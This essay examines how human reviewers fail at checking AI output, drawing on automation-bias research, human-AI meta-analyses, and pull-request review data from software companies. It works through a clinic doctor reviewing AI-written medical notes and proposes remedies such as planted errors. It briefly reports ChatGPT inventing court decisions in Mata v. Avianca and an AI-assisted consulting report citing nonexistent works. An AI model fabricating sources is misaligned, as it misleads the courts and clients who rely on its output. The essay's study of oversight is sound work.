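*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raises concerns about this kind of job in industry, where a person watches a computer control a process and stands ready to take over. Designers often think people are unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, including emergencies.

Taking over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But an operator who only watches gets no practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice may overshoot repeatedly and then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of those corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the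 plant was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators may also be unable to judge the computer's decisions, because designers installed it to make better or faster decisions than the operators can.

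Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the supervisors of her time relied on skills they had learned by doing the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and it is mainly about processes that keep running while the operator thinks. The clinic's doctor can take her time over a note. She still chooses doses every day, so she will probably remain good at prescribing, but she is more likely to lose the habit of writing instructions and noticing what is missing from them. The problem of attention applies to her more directly, since nearly every note she reads is correct.

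### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposes that both result from how people divide their attention. It found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are prone to both, and training doesn't easily remove either.

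In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The doctor shows automation bias if she accepts "50 mg" although she remembers saying fifteen. She shows complacency if the summary leaves out a warning about alcohol and she doesn't notice because she has stopped reading closely.

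*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

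| Doctors' results | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases where both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors got the main diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of the faulty cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). On that estimate, they resisted the wrong advice in most of these cases but were wrong about four times as often as the other group.

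The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. Some doctors might have missed those diagnoses without AI. The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44. Half the cases contained an AI error, which might have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be at work.

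Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American randomised trial, found that giving doctors a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model alone scored higher than either group of doctors. A reviewer has to know when to overrule the system and when to accept its advice, and the two trials together suggest that doctors find both difficult.

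### People with AI against the better of the two

The same difficulty appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people using AI. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

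The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
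| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel figures show how a weak reviewer can do damage. Out of 100 reviews, the AI gets 27 wrong. If people corrected 40 per cent of those, they would gain about 11 right answers. If they also overruled 20 per cent of the AI's 73 right answers, they would lose about 15, and the final score would be 69. (The experiment doesn't report these two percentages, but they fit its result.)

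A better AI leaves less room for such mistakes. If it were right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who corrected 40 per cent of its errors would gain less than one right answer per 100, and she would cancel that gain by overruling 0.8 per cent of the right ones. The clinic's doctor is unlikely to change a correct dose because she remembers what she said. A reviewer who has to work out the answer for herself is more likely to overrule a correct one.

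The overall loss appears again in newer work, although earlier results gave some reason to hope it would disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues had collected from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

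The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The two reviews have overlapping margins of error, so the reviews don't show that the loss has grown.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. In the typical experiment from the 2024 review, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. The average effect was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17).

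This objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback. The missing feedback may also make the experiments more realistic, since the clinic's doctor will probably never find out if she approves a wrong dose.

Both reviews measure average performance, which doesn't fully capture a reviewer's value. A clinic might accept a few unnecessary corrections from its doctors if they also caught a dose that would put a patient in hospital. Most of these experiments can't show whether people are good at catching such errors, because they didn't test rare and serious errors separately.

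### When errors become rare

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. The figures in this table are invented:

| Per 1,000 notes | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes | 200 | 20 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 95% | 40% |
| Wrong notes that get through | 10 | 12 |

The newer system makes a tenth as many errors as the older one, yet slightly more errors reach patients because the doctor reads its notes less carefully. An error in every fifth note keeps her alert when she uses the older system, but she can go through 50 of the newer system's notes on average before she comes across one.

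This reversal can happen only if the reviewer starts out very good, because the share of errors she misses must grow more than tenfold to outweigh a tenfold improvement in the system. Here it grows from 5 to 60 per cent. If she had caught only 80 per cent of the older system's errors, she would have let through 40 wrong notes per 1,000. The newer system makes only 20, so it would be safer even if nobody reviewed its notes.

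There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for particular objects. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. In a simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it. Complacency falls sharply when a system's reliability varies over time, which suggests that a long run of good performance helps cause it.

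The picture experiment doesn't support the idea that a better component makes the whole system less safe, however. When the objects became 50 times rarer, the share that volunteers missed rose only about fourfold. Out of 1,000 pictures, they would have missed 35 objects when the objects were common and three when they were rare. A better component will usually make the whole system safer, though by less than its own improvement suggests.

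The clinic could still do worse than those volunteers, who were looking for one kind of object and had no other task, while the doctor also has patients to see. A better system's remaining errors are also likely to be more plausible. And if the clinic starts using the system for more dangerous medicines because a doctor approves every note, the added risk may outweigh the benefit of the lower error rate.

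### More output for the same reviewers

Software companies are a good place to study overloaded reviewers, because their systems record who reviewed what. Programmers submit each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

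The developers did not reach the target until the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, although in their main estimate the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Some of the rest reflects a general rise across the company. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so others may see a smaller increase.

The number of people reviewing did not keep up:

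| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (relative number) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (relative number) | 100 | 150 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by a program | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent while the total number more than tripled, so about nine times as many now go through without human review. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now 310. About 99 of those have no human review, compared with 11 of the original 100.

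A smaller share of the remaining reviews also included comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers would probably have commented on more pull requests if they had read the additional ones as carefully, although some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

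Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. The errors may also still be there, since developers can reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss unfixed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

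The evidence from public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so reviewers may be skipping the work of a few very productive people more than AI-written code in general.

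### When professionals don't look

Review can also fail when errors are easy to check. Pan and colleagues mention a report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed, partly because the report cited a book that a colleague of his had never written.

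Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting filing, which cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

A junior employee could have prevented either failure by spending an afternoon looking up every reference. The people who signed presumably assumed that a citation in the right format came from a real source, or that somebody else had checked it. The errors came to light because someone outside, such as an opponent who wanted to win the case, had a reason to look. The clinic's notes have no opposing party to check them, and a patient who can't compare the languages can't do it either.

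We can't use these cases to work out how often professional review fails, because nobody can count the documents whose invented sources went unnoticed. The errors in these cases are also easy to catch. A citation to a real judgment that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is much harder to spot than a citation to an invented one, because the reviewer has to read the judgment.

### Losing the skill to review

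A reviewer also needs to be able to recognise a right answer. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres suggests that this ability can fade when AI does part of the work. Doctors there had started using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In colonoscopies they did without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth about 28 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it, and about 22 per cent of the time afterwards.

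If the drop was real, about a fifth of the examinations that would once have found a growth no longer did. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the later ones may have had fewer growths. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a marker to appear. That would be no better for the patient, though a habit may be easier to restore than a skill.

These doctors had learned to find growths before the software arrived. The next generation may never learn to do it without the software, as Bainbridge's contemporaries feared would happen with plant operators and manual control. A young doctor who has only edited AI summaries might not know that good instructions should include the tablet count, and so wouldn't notice if it were missing.

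Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The clinic could have each doctor write a few notes a week without the system. This would use up some of the time the system saves, but it would give the clinic fresh human notes to compare with the system's.

### What might help

One remedy is to show reviewers which advice needs closer checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light rating and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to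 13.9 points.

The ratings averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families, so the trial mainly tested whether doctors benefit from an automatic check. The errors were also artificial, and the other models might share a mistake that ChatGPT makes naturally. The light could then be green, and a doctor who relied on it might look less carefully than she would have without it. The trial also didn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

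Reviewers can instead commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should protect them from automation bias, since a suggestion they haven't seen can't influence them, but it adds work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too. The method therefore suits small, important parts of a task. Before the summary appears, the clinic's doctor could type just the dose rather than the whole note, which takes a few seconds. The software could then compare her dose with the one in the summary.

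A third possibility is to plant errors, as airport security does when it adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Reviewers then see errors more often and get the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That risk seems smaller if the software reveals each planted error as soon as the doctor has approved or rejected the note. The software must also block the note so that the planted error doesn't cause a real accident.

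Planted errors also measure what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose ten doctors each get one planted wrong dose a week. After ten weeks, they have caught 40 of the 100. If they also caught eight real wrong doses in that time, there were probably about 20 real ones in total (8 ÷ 0.40), and about 12 reached patients. These estimates are too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The clinic should therefore copy errors its system has made, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", and avoid obviously wrong doses.

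Dividing the work differently may help more than asking people to concentrate. In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain the correlation. In the clinic, the doctor could confirm only the medicine, dose and timing, and leave the wording to the software.

Limiting how much a reviewer has to check follows from the same idea. In another invented example, a doctor has an hour to review 60 notes. She catches 40 per cent of errors if she spends one minute on each note, and 90 per cent if she spends three.

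| How she spends the hour | Share of serious errors caught |
|---|---|
| One minute on each of the 60 notes | 40% |
| Three minutes on each of 20 notes chosen at random | 30% |
| Three minutes on each of the 20 riskiest notes, which contain 80% of the serious errors | 72% |
| Three minutes on each note, with output limited to 20 notes | 90% |

Reading fewer notes carefully is better than skimming them all only if the clinic can tell which ones are risky. The doctor catches the largest share of errors if the clinic limits the number of notes it produces, but the other 40 patients then need an interpreter or have to wait. The clinic could send those patients unreviewed notes about matters such as parking and appointment times, and reserve the doctor's hour for reviewing notes about prescriptions.
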